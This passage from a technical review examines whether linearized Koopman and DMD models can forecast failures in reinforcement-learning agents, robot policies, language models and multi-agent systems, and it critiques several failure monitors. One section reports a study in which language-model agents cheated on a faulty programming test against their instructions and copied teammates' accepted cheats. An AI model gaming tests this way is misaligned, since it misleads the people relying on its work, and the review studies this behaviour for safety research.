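| Task | Aim | Possible actions | Fitted models of better agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Keep a pole upright on a cart | 2 | More stable |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft gently on a pad | 4 | More stable |
| Acrobot | Swing a hanging two-part arm above a line | 3 | Less stable |

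The difference makes sense because a balanced pole and a landed spacecraft stay where they are, while an Acrobot agent has to build up a swing from rest and would fail if its motion quickly died away.

The largest eigenvalue has no fixed meaning as a safety signal. An alarm that went off when it rose above 1 might catch a failing CartPole agent, but it would also go off when an Acrobot agent learned its task. To decide whether a high or a low eigenvalue should trigger the alarm, an engineer has to know what good behavior looks like in the task. This is easy to specify for balancing a pole, but much harder for an agent with many different jobs.

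PPO agents ended up more controllable than A2C agents on all three tasks. They were also more stable on CartPole and LunarLander and less stable on Acrobot, which is the favorable direction for each task. The study suggests this may help explain why PPO is so widely used. However, after 6,000 epochs on Acrobot, the two algorithms had very different normalized ranks but similar rewards, so a large difference in this measure doesn't always come with a visible difference in performance.

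### A flat reward while the fitted model changes

The study's most interesting result for forecasting comes from A2C on CartPole. Over the first 1,000 training epochs, the agents' average reward stayed nearly flat, but the largest eigenvalue and the normalized rank both changed. The reward then rose over the next 1,000 epochs.

Researchers who study grokking call a quantity that changes during such a plateau a hidden progress measure, because the network may be building something useful before its score improves. In CartPole, an agent might begin to correct the pole's motion more consistently but still drop it almost as soon as before. The study proposes that stability and controllability could reveal such progress.

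The evidence that these measures can predict changes in reward is thin. The study covered one episode, with one algorithm on one task, and analyzed only a few checkpoints, so the timing is coarse. It set no rule for when a change in the measures counts as a forecast and therefore has no false-alarm rate. Most agents still training on CartPole eventually improve, so predicting higher reward at every early checkpoint would often be right without any fitting.

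Rapid change in an eigenvalue is also an unreliable sign of progress, because the change can be in the wrong direction. A2C agents changed their stability faster than PPO agents on all three tasks. On Acrobot, this gave them an early advantage. On CartPole, they became less stable, which was the wrong direction, and according to the study, this is why A2C needed more training there.

The 25 runs would allow a better test. If the measures predict improvement, reward should rise earliest in the runs where the measures move earliest, as happened with the early component in Howe's transformers. The comparison should include simpler signals from the same trials, such as the average tilt of the pole or how often the agent switches direction. For safety, it matters more whether the measures move before a fall in reward or a collapse in training. The CartPole episode is not a test of this because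 it concerns an improvement.

The tasks were also easy for this method because every environment was deterministic, its rules did not change with time, and the agent could see the full state. The study leaves abstract tasks such as chess to future work and suggests they may need richer observables than delays.

### Why the fitted environment depends on the policy

CartPole's physics does not change while an agent trains, so the fitted matrices A and B change only because agents visit different states and choose different actions in them. If A and B described the environment correctly everywhere, they would be the same for every agent at every checkpoint.

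An example from Proctor and colleagues shows how much the policy can affect the fitted model. A variable x₁ grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step without control, and a controller applies u = −x₁, so the recorded values halve at each step (4, 2, 1, 0.5). DMD on these values gives an eigenvalue of 0.5, which describes the environment and the controller together. Proctor and colleagues recovered the environment's eigenvalue of 1.5, but only by specifying in the regression that an input of 1 raises x₁ by 1.

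Without that knowledge, fitting x₁′ = ax₁ + bu can determine only that a − b = 0.5. The pseudoinverse then gives the smallest solution, a = 0.25 and b = −0.25. This model reproduces every recorded step exactly, but 0.25 is not an eigenvalue of either the environment or the combined system, and the input seems to push in the wrong direction.

A one-hot action jumps between values as the state changes, so it is not a linear function of the state. In an exactly linear environment without noise, that would usually be enough to separate A from B. But CartPole is nonlinear, and the nonlinear part of the motion ends up in the estimates of A and B, in the residual, or in both.

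Suppose that an environment follows

x′ = 1.1x − 0.2x³ + 0.1u

where u is −1 or 1 and the agent always pushes x toward zero. If the recorded states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear fit is x′ = 0.92x + 0.06u. If a more skillful agent keeps x between −0.1 and 0.1, with its states again spread evenly, the fit is x′ = 1.10x + 0.10u. The eigenvalue has crossed the unit circle, though the environment is the same and the second agent is in better control. With the opposite sign on the cubic term, keeping x in the narrower range would lower the eigenvalue instead.

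Better observables would reduce this effect but could not remove it on CartPole. Mezić and colleagues give the exact condition under which a nonlinear system can take the form z′ = Az + Bu with the state recoverable from z. There must be a linear change of coordinates after which every nonlinear term depends only on variables that the input cannot affect. CartPole fails this condition because gravity pulls on the pole in proportion to the sine of its angle, and the agent's pushes change that angle.

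When an agent has only two to four possible actions, one could instead fit a separate matrix for each action. This is more flexible, but the agent keeps switching between actions, and the eigenvalues of the individual matrices do not determine whether the resulting motion is stable.

Control engineers have long known that feedback can bias estimates of a system's dynamics. Dahdah and Forbes (2023) point out in *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation* that treating a controller's output as an independent input can distort these estimates, because the output depends on the system's own past. Their method uses the controller's known equations to fit the environment and the combined system at the same time. They tested it on a simulated Duffing oscillator and a real inverted pendulum.

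They also note that fits to unstable systems are hard to judge, because even an accurate model can have prediction errors that grow without limit. The usual penalties against large coefficients may also make the fitted model stable when the real system is not. The system and its controller together are easier to check if the controller keeps the system stable.

Their method assumes a linear controller, but an agent's policy is a neural network. However, an engineer who has the agent can run it on any state, which suggests fitting separate models for two questions that the single fit with A and B does not answer cleanly. To find out whether the agent's current behavior is stable, one can leave out the action and fit the combined system directly. To learn about the environment, one can replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, so that the inputs no longer follow from the state.

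### What happens when the behavior changes

A model fitted to data from one policy may be inaccurate for the next. It may also be inaccurate in deployment, where the agent may meet states it never visited during testing. Studies that train agents inside fitted models show that these errors can be large, because a learning agent moves toward whatever earns reward in the model.

*Data-driven control of spatiotemporal chaos with reduced-order neural ODE-based models* (2022) fitted a linear model, DMD with inputs, to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in space and time. An agent trained in this model did well there by exploiting motions that the real equation does not produce, but in the real system it failed to reduce the quantity it was supposed to minimize.

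*Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) compared two ways of fitting a model to a fluid heated from below, one using data from random actions and the other collecting new data as the policy changed. The second predicted more accurately in the states that mattered to the policy. Agents trained only in fitted models still fell short of the best known performance. Starting in the fitted model and finishing in the full simulation closed that gap and cut training time by more than 40 percent.

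Data from random actions therefore let an engineer separate the agent's effects from the environment's, but include many states the agent would never visit. Data from the agent's own actions mix these effects, though they cover the states it does visit. An engineer who wants a warning would probably need both kinds of data, and would have to refit the model whenever the policy changed.

Cozma, Harris and Qi (2025) work within this limit in *KIPPO*, which adds a learned linear model to PPO and requires it to be accurate only along the current policy's trajectories, usually for 8 to 32 steps. With four runs per environment, average reward was 6 to 60 percent higher than with ordinary PPO, and variation between runs was up to 91 percent lower. *KIPPO* uses the model only to give the agent a better description of its state, not to plan or predict problems.

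Some learned models would also be unsuitable for measuring controllability. *Learning Koopman Representations with Controllability Guarantees* (Miao et al., 2026) constructs the matrices so that the model is always controllable. This is useful for designing a controller, but full rank is then no evidence that the agent itself is controllable.

### Predicting what a robot will see

A real robot's state is harder to write down than a cart and pole's. Another option is to use the activations, or internal signals, of the model controlling the robot as the state. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. OpenVLA learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, which they count as a special case of reinforcement learning.

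Molinari and colleagues use Koopman theory only as motivation, and do not fit a Koopman matrix or compute any eigenvalues. They treat a robot with a fixed policy as one system and prove that, with unlimited data and unlimited observables, a Koopman fit to the activations would recover any future measurement. The proof also assumes that the system runs forever and that its trajectory visits states in representative proportions. OpenVLA does not meet all of these conditions, because it has a fixed number of activations and robot tasks end.

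They trained probes, small models that predict one quantity from another. Each probe used the activations at one of four layers to predict the change in the image embedding, the list of numbers that encodes the camera image, over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives the best R² on held-out data for each group of tasks.

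| Task group | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Different goals | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Different objects | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Different layouts | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Predictions improved as the probes looked more steps ahead, because changes over a single step are mostly noise. They did not improve significantly beyond 30 steps, and R² fell after about 100. Linear probes had a higher R² than small neural networks in 42 of 48 comparisons, although only 13 of these differences were significant at the 95 percent level. Giving the probes a window of past steps, much like delay coordinates, led to overfitting and did not help.

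Molinari and colleagues also trained probes on the current image embedding alone, because a probe might learn how scenes usually change without using anything OpenVLA has computed. The probes that used OpenVLA's activations did better in every case, so the researchers conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal model of how its surroundings change. They found little evidence of such a model in an early checkpoint.

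The comparison somewhat favors the activations, because the probes trained on them could use several layers and, in 12 of the 16 results in the table, the best probe also received the image embedding. The results show that the activations contain information about the next few seconds of a task. But the probes predict ordinary changes in the scene, and Molinari and colleagues did not test them on failures, so the results do not show that a fit to the activations could reveal that the robot is about to fail.

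Mahato and Ren (2026) studied that question with a simpler method in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. They then trained a logistic regression on one layer's activations to recognize the steps shortly before a failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that used no activations, only how much the robot's actions varied when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.496, about chance.

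The high score comes from favorable conditions, since fitting and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the camera image was shifted instead of covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689. With the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on undisturbed episodes, the monitor still raised 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of the 100 undisturbed episodes in the main experiment, but an operator who had to stop the robot about three times per episode would soon ignore them.

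## Language models, from hidden states to groups of agents

A language model's state is much larger than the four numbers that described the CartPole agents and their environment. With the weights fixed, the model's next-token probabilities depend on its context, all the text it has read or written so far, which grows with each new token. Researchers have therefore fitted linear models to smaller stand-ins for this state, such as the activations in one layer, a short numerical description of a prompt and its response, or the beliefs of simulated agents.

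### A spectrum as a training signal

Molinari and colleagues used Koopman theory only to motivate their probes of a robot's activations. In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a Koopman operator to language models that were learning to solve mathematics and image problems.

These models learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes several answers, an automatic checker grades them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The model soon assigns too much probability to a few next tokens, stops sampling alternatives and improves more slowly. The usual remedies encourage more random token choices. Zhang and colleagues instead encourage variety in the dynamics of the hidden states, which are the last layer's activations at each token.

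1. Before the first update, collect hidden states from the model's answers and use them to learn a dictionary of 50 observables. Each observable is a weighted sum of activations, squeezed to a value between 0 and 1. The learning minimizes a residual like the one Colbrook and colleagues use to detect false eigenvalues. The dictionary then stays fixed.
2. For each new answer, fit the 50-by-50 matrix that best carries the observables from one token to the next.
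3. Compute the variance of the sizes of its eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues call this dynamic spectral dispersion.
4. Add a term to the training objective that favors high dispersion, but only in answers that beat the group's average. If an answer's dispersion exceeds a threshold, add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version.

Four eigenvalues of size 0.9 have a dispersion of 0, while four with sizes 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have a dispersion of 0.115. Zhang and colleagues interpret low dispersion as a sign of rigid, repetitive computation.

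After training with the method, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 49.1 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 37.6 percent after ordinary GRPO and 42.8 percent for the best competing method with scores on all six. On seven benchmarks that combine images and text, a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way averaged 53.2 percent, slightly above the previous best of 52.5. Each training step took 10 to 12 percent longer.

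It is much less clear that dispersion could be used to predict training problems. In ordinary GRPO, it fell sharply within the first 50 steps, and progress later stalled. But the randomness of the token choices, which is easier to measure, also fell over that period, and Zhang and colleagues did not test which was the better predictor.

High dispersion does not guarantee good answers or stable training either. Rewarding random token choices raised dispersion in an image-and-text model but made its answers worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the threshold in step 4, dispersion kept growing and training collapsed after about 50 steps. Across individual answers, dispersion did not correlate strongly with correctness.

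Dispersion also doesn't show whether eigenvalues lie inside or outside the unit circle. Eigenvalue sizes of 1.2 and 0.8 have the same variance as 0.7 and 0.3, although only the first pair includes a growing pattern. The threshold of 10 that Zhang and colleagues use suggests that some of the eigenvalues are artifacts. A variance above 10 requires at least one eigenvalue with a size above about 3.2, which means a pattern that more than triples with every token. Such growth cannot last when every observable lies between 0 and 1.

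The fitted matrix describes an answer the model has already written, and the method never uses the matrix to predict later hidden states. Such a forecast would be difficult because each next hidden state depends on a randomly chosen token and all earlier tokens, not just on the current hidden state.

### Ranking the words that matter

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) used DMD to find which words lead a model to classify a text as it does. They fine-tuned three language models to recognize positive and negative reviews, fake news and hateful posts. Each snapshot is one layer's output as the model reads a token, minus that layer's output for an empty prompt. DMD splits the sequence of snapshots into modes, and a word ranks highly if the change it causes lies mostly along the five leading modes.

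Joshi and colleagues compared these rankings with lists of important words from GPT-4.1. For negative reviews and a Llama model, their method recovered 68 percent of the listed words, and principal component analysis (PCA) recovered 66 percent. PCA finds the directions in which the snapshots vary most and ignores their order, so the small gap suggests that the order added little.

A more direct test is to hide the top-ranked words and see how much the model's accuracy drops. Across three models and three types of text, hiding the words ranked highest by PCA caused a larger drop than hiding those ranked highest by DMD in seven of nine comparisons. When the Llama model classified hateful posts, the drop was 57 percent for PCA and 46 percent for DMD.

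This method describes how a model processes a sentence, but it doesn't forecast anything. To predict the next hidden state, the matrix would also have to predict the next word the reviewer typed. That word is an outside input, like an agent's action in CartPole, but the fit has no term for it.

### A model as a map from prompts to responses

Another approach ignores the activations and treats the whole model as a function L that turns a prompt x into a response L(x). The two may have different forms, such as a long article and a short summary, so L need not be a rule that one can apply repeatedly. Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026), in *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, therefore use a more general operator than Koopman's:

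(Cf)(x) = f(L(x))

Here f is any measurement of a response, and Cf is the corresponding measurement of the prompt. If f is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, then Cf is 1 for exactly the prompts the model refuses. C is linear for the same reason as the Koopman operator, which is the special case where inputs and outputs belong to the same space.

To estimate C, Chowdhury and colleagues used an embedding model to turn every prompt and response into 768 numbers. They kept the 25 directions with the most variation for the prompts and another 25 for the responses, then used ordinary linear regression to fit the matrix that best predicts the response features from the prompt features. They used 220 prompts for each of three tasks, with responses from people and from four small language models.

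A matrix that maps one set of features to a different set has no useful eigenvalues, so they examined its singular values instead. Once the features on each side are transformed to be uncorrelated and equally variable, the singular values lie between 0 and 1. For a singular value s, the prompt features account for a share s² of the variation in one pattern of response features, and the remaining 1 − s² is the error for that pattern.

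| Task | Largest singular value | Average of s² |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Brainstorming | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Creative writing | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Prompts paired with random responses | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The linear fit therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in summaries and about half in creative writing. These figures come from the pairs used for the fit, not from new prompts. The standard correction for the number of features lowers the first three averages to about 0.63, 0.50 and 0.46.

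Random pairing shows that the relation isn't due to chance, but much of it could reflect a shared topic. For example, a summary of an article about whales is also about whales. A useful baseline would predict that the response has the same embedding as the prompt.

Within each task, the singular values were similar for people and all four models. They seem to depend more on the task than on who is responding, which makes them less useful for detecting a change in one model's behavior. The fit also cannot represent anything outside the 25 features, so it may miss a safety-relevant detail that takes up only a few words.

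Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the same prompt always produces the same response, and leave random sampling to future work. With sampling, as with random batches in training, the operator would give only expected values. If a model refused a request half the time, the expected embedding would lie between the embeddings of a refusal and a helpful answer, and might resemble neither. An engineer can measure how much the responses vary by giving the model the same prompt many times.

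They also hope to analyze chains of agents this way. If agent A passes its response to agent B, the operator for the pair is the product of their two operators, so one could multiply the fitted matrices, but the errors compound. If a pattern keeps 0.8 of its strength in each fit and passes directly from one to the next, only 0.33 remains after five agents, even though the real text may still contain that information. If a model keeps rewriting its own output, repeatedly multiplying by a fitted matrix whose singular values are all below 1 would always forecast that the text settles down, whether or not it does.

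### Loops that settle and loops that wander

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) observed such a loop directly. An 8-billion-parameter model received a sentence with an instruction, and its output became the sentence for the next step. Only the sentence carried over between steps, so it was the complete state apart from the randomness of sampling.

Tacheny distinguishes three regimes. A contractive loop eventually stays within one cluster of similar texts, an oscillatory loop moves back and forth between several clusters, and an exploratory loop never settles. He measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale adjusted to match human judgments. He ran one 50-step loop for each of two instructions, starting both from the same sentence about how music connects people.

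| | Make the sentence more fluent but keep its meaning | Summarize the sentence and negate its main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable clusters | Yes | None |
| Regime | Contractive | Exploratory |

The model and starting sentence were the same, so the instruction alone changed the regime. But each instruction practically describes its result, so an engineer could have predicted both outcomes from the prompts. Neither loop oscillated, although one might expect negating a sentence twice to restore it.

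"Contractive" is also a strong word for the first loop. In dynamical systems, a contraction brings different starting points closer together, but Tacheny used only one. The sentences kept changing until the last step, and their meaning drifted despite the instruction to preserve it. Around step 20, they began to mention shared emotions, which the original sentence did not mention, and most later versions kept this idea.

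A medium threshold for what counts as a cluster shows this drift as a move from one cluster to another, but a looser threshold puts all 50 steps in a single cluster and hides the drift. A monitor would need a threshold suited to the change it is meant to detect. The study describes completed runs and does not forecast such changes.

### A convergence certificate for simulated debates

In *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, Khan and Dey (2026) forecast how many rounds a group of agents needs to reach agreement. Their agents are vectors rather than language models, and follow a formula meant to imitate a debate.

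Each agent i has a belief xᵢ, which stands for the embedding of its current message. It can read messages only from its neighbors in a communication network. In each round, it gives every neighbor j, and itself, a weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(β cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(β cos(xᵢ, xₖ))

where cos measures similarity and the sum runs over the agent and its neighbors. It then moves part of the way toward the weighted average:

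xᵢ′ = (1 − α)xᵢ + α Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

Some simulations also add random noise. The number α sets how quickly agents' beliefs change, and β sets how strongly agents favor others with similar beliefs. Suppose an agent has one neighbor, whose belief has a similarity of 0 with its own. The neighbor gets half the weight at β = 0, about 8 percent at β = 2.5, and 0.25 percent at β = 6. The system is linear only at β = 0, because otherwise the weights depend on the beliefs.

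The state consists of all the agents' beliefs. Khan and Dey record several debates, subtract the group's average belief in each round, and fit extended DMD using a dictionary that contains the remaining differences and 40 to 60 random cosine functions of those differences. They discard eigenvalues with magnitude 0.985 or more, treating them as conserved quantities. The largest remaining eigenvalue, λ₂, gives the rate at which the most persistent disagreement dies out.

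If D is the size of the disagreement relative to its starting value, the forecast is that D falls below a tolerance ε by round

T = ln(C/ε) / (−ln |λ₂|)

Khan and Dey set C to 1 and ε to 0.05. In one test, the fit gave |λ₂| = 0.881, so the deadline was round 24.

### What the certificate guarantees

Khan and Dey prove that the deadline holds under two conditions. The disagreement must be a sum of Koopman modes that each decay at least as fast as λ₂, and the starting magnitudes of these modes must add up to at most C times the starting disagreement.

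C = 1 is the smallest value that the second condition allows, although they call it the worst case. The modes add up to the starting disagreement, so their lengths total at least its length, and can total much more if the modes partly cancel. Suppose a disagreement consists of one mode, (1, 0.1), minus another, (1, 0), with eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.9. It starts at (0, 0.1). After one round, the first mode has shrunk to a tenth of its size, and the disagreement is (−0.8, 0.01), eight times its starting size. With C = 1, the deadline for falling below 5 percent of the starting size is round 29, but the disagreement does not fall that low until round 51.

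Such cancellation is more likely when influence runs mainly in one direction, as when a critic comments on a planner's work but not the reverse. Khan and Dey leave groups whose agents have different roles to future research.

The rule for discarding eigenvalues is a more serious problem because, like the correction in KOMET, it removes the evidence needed to detect instability. It discards every eigenvalue of size 0.985 or more, including those above 1, so the calculation would miss a growing disagreement. The remaining eigenvalues always give a deadline of round 199 or earlier.

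In one of Khan and Dey's simulations, at β = 6, no group reached agreement within 200 rounds, but the estimated |λ₂| of 0.983 implies a deadline of round 175. They recognize that this deadline can't be trusted, and their released software no longer gives one when the eigenvalue is too close to 1, though the right cutoff remains an open question.

About ten recorded debates were enough to estimate |λ₂| to within a few hundredths. Errors that small matter here too, because a |λ₂| of 0.95 gives a deadline of round 59, while 0.98 gives round 149.

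### How well the deadlines worked

Khan and Dey tested 24 configurations with 8 to 32 agents. For each, they fitted the model to 12 debates and compared its deadline with the average round at which 20 new debates reached agreement. A deadline counts as late enough if it is no earlier than that average. All the methods in the table used the same debates.

| Method | Correlation with actual times, on a log scale | Median ratio of forecast to actual time | Deadlines late enough |
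|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman fit | 0.94 | 1.92 | 100% |
| Theory based on the communication network | 0.75 | 0.84 | 50% |
| Exponential curve fitted to the disagreement | 0.87 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Always five rounds | – | 0.23 | 4% |

The Koopman deadlines were the safest, largely because they were about twice as long as necessary. The exponential curve estimated the actual time better, with a typical error of 31 percent, compared with 92 percent for Koopman. Doubling the exponential curve's deadlines would make them about as cautious as the Koopman ones, so the comparison should include that version. A deadline later than the average does not guarantee that every debate will finish in time.

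The nonlinear observables made no useful difference. In 12 configurations, the correlation was 0.87 with plain DMD and 0.85 with the larger dictionary, and all deadlines were late enough with both. Khan and Dey explain that the groups were already close enough to agreement for linear observables to suffice.

Another experiment came closer to a sudden change. When the researchers raised β from 2 to 3, the gap between |λ₂| and 1 shrank by a factor of five, and the debates took much longer to reach agreement. However, they ran and fitted new debates for each value of β, so the method measured the slowdown after it had occurred and did not predict it from the debates at β = 2.

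In a simulated question-answering task, the majority answer did not change from the deadline onward in any of the 60 new debates, but it was correct only 67 percent of the time. The certificate covers only agreement, and a group can agree on a wrong answer or adopt the same bad behavior.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents built on real language models learn to cheat from one another. The spread of cheating is an example of a change that a linearized forecasting method would need to predict. The study measures how a behavior spreads through a group over several rounds, but it does not fit a Koopman operator or compute eigenvalues.

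Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each one once per round.

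When agents using the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
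| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat has by far the largest effect, so the response is strongly nonlinear. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cheats spread even after an AI reviewer rejected them. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record cheated too.

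To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11 percent of the remaining agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. Over all rounds, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent after three rounds.

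A rise in the share of cheaters from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 1.4 per round. This is outside the unit circle, which would correctly indicate that cheating is spreading. But a model with a single growing mode would predict a share of 114 percent four rounds later. As in the small network that learns one feature, early growth isn't enough to predict where the rise will stop.

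By then anyone counting the cheating would see it too. An early warning would have to come before the first cheat, when there is no cheating from which to estimate a growth rate, and a fit could easily classify the group as stable. Planting a cheat in a test copy of the group, as Vaid did, measures the response directly and needs no linear model, but the engineer must already know which behavior to plant.

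The result of such a test may not apply to other tasks either. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid also notes that all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

### Why text makes a poor closed state

The simulated beliefs in Khan and Dey's debates form a closed state, meaning that they alone determine the next round, apart from random noise. Embeddings of real agents' messages usually do not form a closed state, because texts with nearly the same embedding can lead to very different behavior.

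In Vaid's experiments, a few words in the record could greatly change how often agents cheated. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. When an agent posted a warning in the team chat, 82 percent of agents still cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted, but only 20 percent did if the cheat had no label. Adding such a line or label might hardly change an embedding of the whole record, which is mostly code.

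Memory causes a similar problem. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. An observer who looked only at the new problem and its empty record could not have told these groups apart.

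Delay coordinates help only if the window of past messages reaches back far enough. An agent may save a note at step 3 and read it again at step 300, and a ten-step window would not include the note for most of the steps in between.

Most deployed systems have further hidden parts. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, point out that software often assembles each prompt from stored memories, search results, tool outputs and messages from other agents, and may shorten or drop some of this information. They propose two checks on such a loop.

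Closure compares what one step returns with what the next step actually receives, allowing for any intended change such as a summary. Contribution measures how much the latest message helps to predict the next one:

contribution = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

Here S is the message one side received, A is its reply, S′ is the message that comes back, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If knowing S alone leaves four equally likely types of next message, and knowing A as well narrows them to two, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1 and the contribution is 0.5.

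Hafez and colleagues applied these measures to conversations between people, between people and language models, and between language models. Replacing each reply with one from another turn reduced the measured contribution by 87 to 92 percent, so the measure responds to the real sequence of messages. But many records were too short to give a clear result. The closure check always passed because the logs contained only one copy of each message, which served as both output and input. Hafez and colleagues did not test either measure on known failures, and they say they have not yet shown that either can detect drift in advance.

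Tools can change the rule that updates the state, as well as the state itself. A search engine may return new results for the same query, or a software update may remove a function that an agent relied on. A linear model fitted before the change then describes the old system, much as earlier control-system fits became inaccurate when an agent's policy changed. Fine-tuning can have the same effect by changing the language model's weights.

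In a test environment, an engineer can avoid some of these problems by saving each agent's full context, its memory and the contents of its tools. Restarting many copies from the same point would show how much the outcomes vary, and changing one item, such as an acceptance label, would show whether the state must include it. An engineer can't save and restart a live website or another company's agent this way, so a forecast from such tests holds only while those outside parts behave as they did during the tests.

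## Warnings of tipping points in ecology, climate and power grids

Warnings based on the Koopman operator are more developed for ecology, climate and power grids than for training runs or AI agents. Researchers in these fields study tipping points, at which a lake, an ocean current or a power grid changes abruptly and may not change back when the original conditions return. They cannot save and restart an ocean, so much of this work relies on a single record of the past. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and the Koopman work builds on this older warning sign, which does not require the Koopman operator.

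### Critical slowing down

Let z be a system's distance from its resting point. Suppose that each step multiplies z by λ and adds noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ²:

z′ = λz + noise

The noise is independent of z, so multiplying both sides by z and averaging removes it. What remains is that the average of z′z is λ times the average of z², which makes λ the correlation between successive values. Squaring both sides and averaging gives the long-run variance V:

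V = λ²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − λ²)

| λ | Correlation between successive values | Variance if σ² = 1 | Steps to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

As λ approaches 1, disturbances last longer and the effects of old noise accumulate. Researchers call this critical slowing down. An observer can detect it without knowing the system's equations by checking whether the correlation and the variance rise in a sliding window of past data.

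If λ approaches −1 instead, as it does for a single weight when the learning rate is too high, the variance still rises but the correlation falls toward −1. An alarm triggered by rising correlation would miss this. Growing oscillations are also a problem, because a model that predicts one variable from one past value cannot represent them. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) note in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that several eigenvalues can be estimated from several variables, but this requires more data for the same accuracy.

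The correlation depends on the time between measurements. If λ is 0.9 per day, the correlation is 0.9 in daily data and 0.48 in weekly data. The return time, −1/ln λ steps, is 9.5 days in both, which is why *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) treats it as the more fundamental measure. *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (Lohmann and Gottwald, 2025) also warns that in a system with many variables, a quantity chosen in advance may not show any significant slowing.

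Forecasting the date of a tipping point also requires an assumption about its type. At a fold, a stable and an unstable resting point meet and disappear. If conditions change steadily as the system approaches a fold, the square of the return rate (1 divided by the return time) falls linearly. At a Hopf bifurcation, an oscillation begins to grow, and under the same steady change the return rate itself falls linearly. Suppose the return rate has dropped from 0.4 to 0.3 per year over 50 years. It will reach zero in another 64 years if the system is approaching a fold, and in another 150 years if it is approaching a Hopf bifurcation.

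Du Plessis and colleagues list further assumptions behind such forecasts. The noise must be small and simple, and conditions must change slowly and in a consistent direction. An extrapolation can fail if conditions reverse, if a different eigenvalue becomes the largest, or if the system is still too far from the tipping point for the straight-line rule to apply. An indicator can also rise for reasons unrelated to lost stability.

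### Tipping while the resting point stays stable

In the tipping described so far, the resting point loses its stability. In rate-induced tipping, the resting point remains stable but moves faster than the system can follow. Take a system with state x and an outside condition u that rises by r at every step:

x′ = 0.9x + u
u′ = u + r

If u stopped changing, x would settle at 10u. While u rises by r per step, this resting point moves by 10r per step, and x trails behind it by a lag that levels off at 100r. The lag is 1 at r = 0.01 and 2 at r = 0.02. Suppose the real system escapes to another state once it is more than 1.5 away from its resting point. It would then tip at the higher speed but not at the lower one. Yet λ is 0.9 in both cases, so neither the correlation nor the variance around the trend would give any warning.

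Third, a large random disturbance can push the system out of a basin that is still stable. Conditions can also pass a tipping point so briefly that the system returns to its old state. Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that when conditions change rapidly, a warning has to account for how they will change, as well as the current state and trend.

### The residual as a warning

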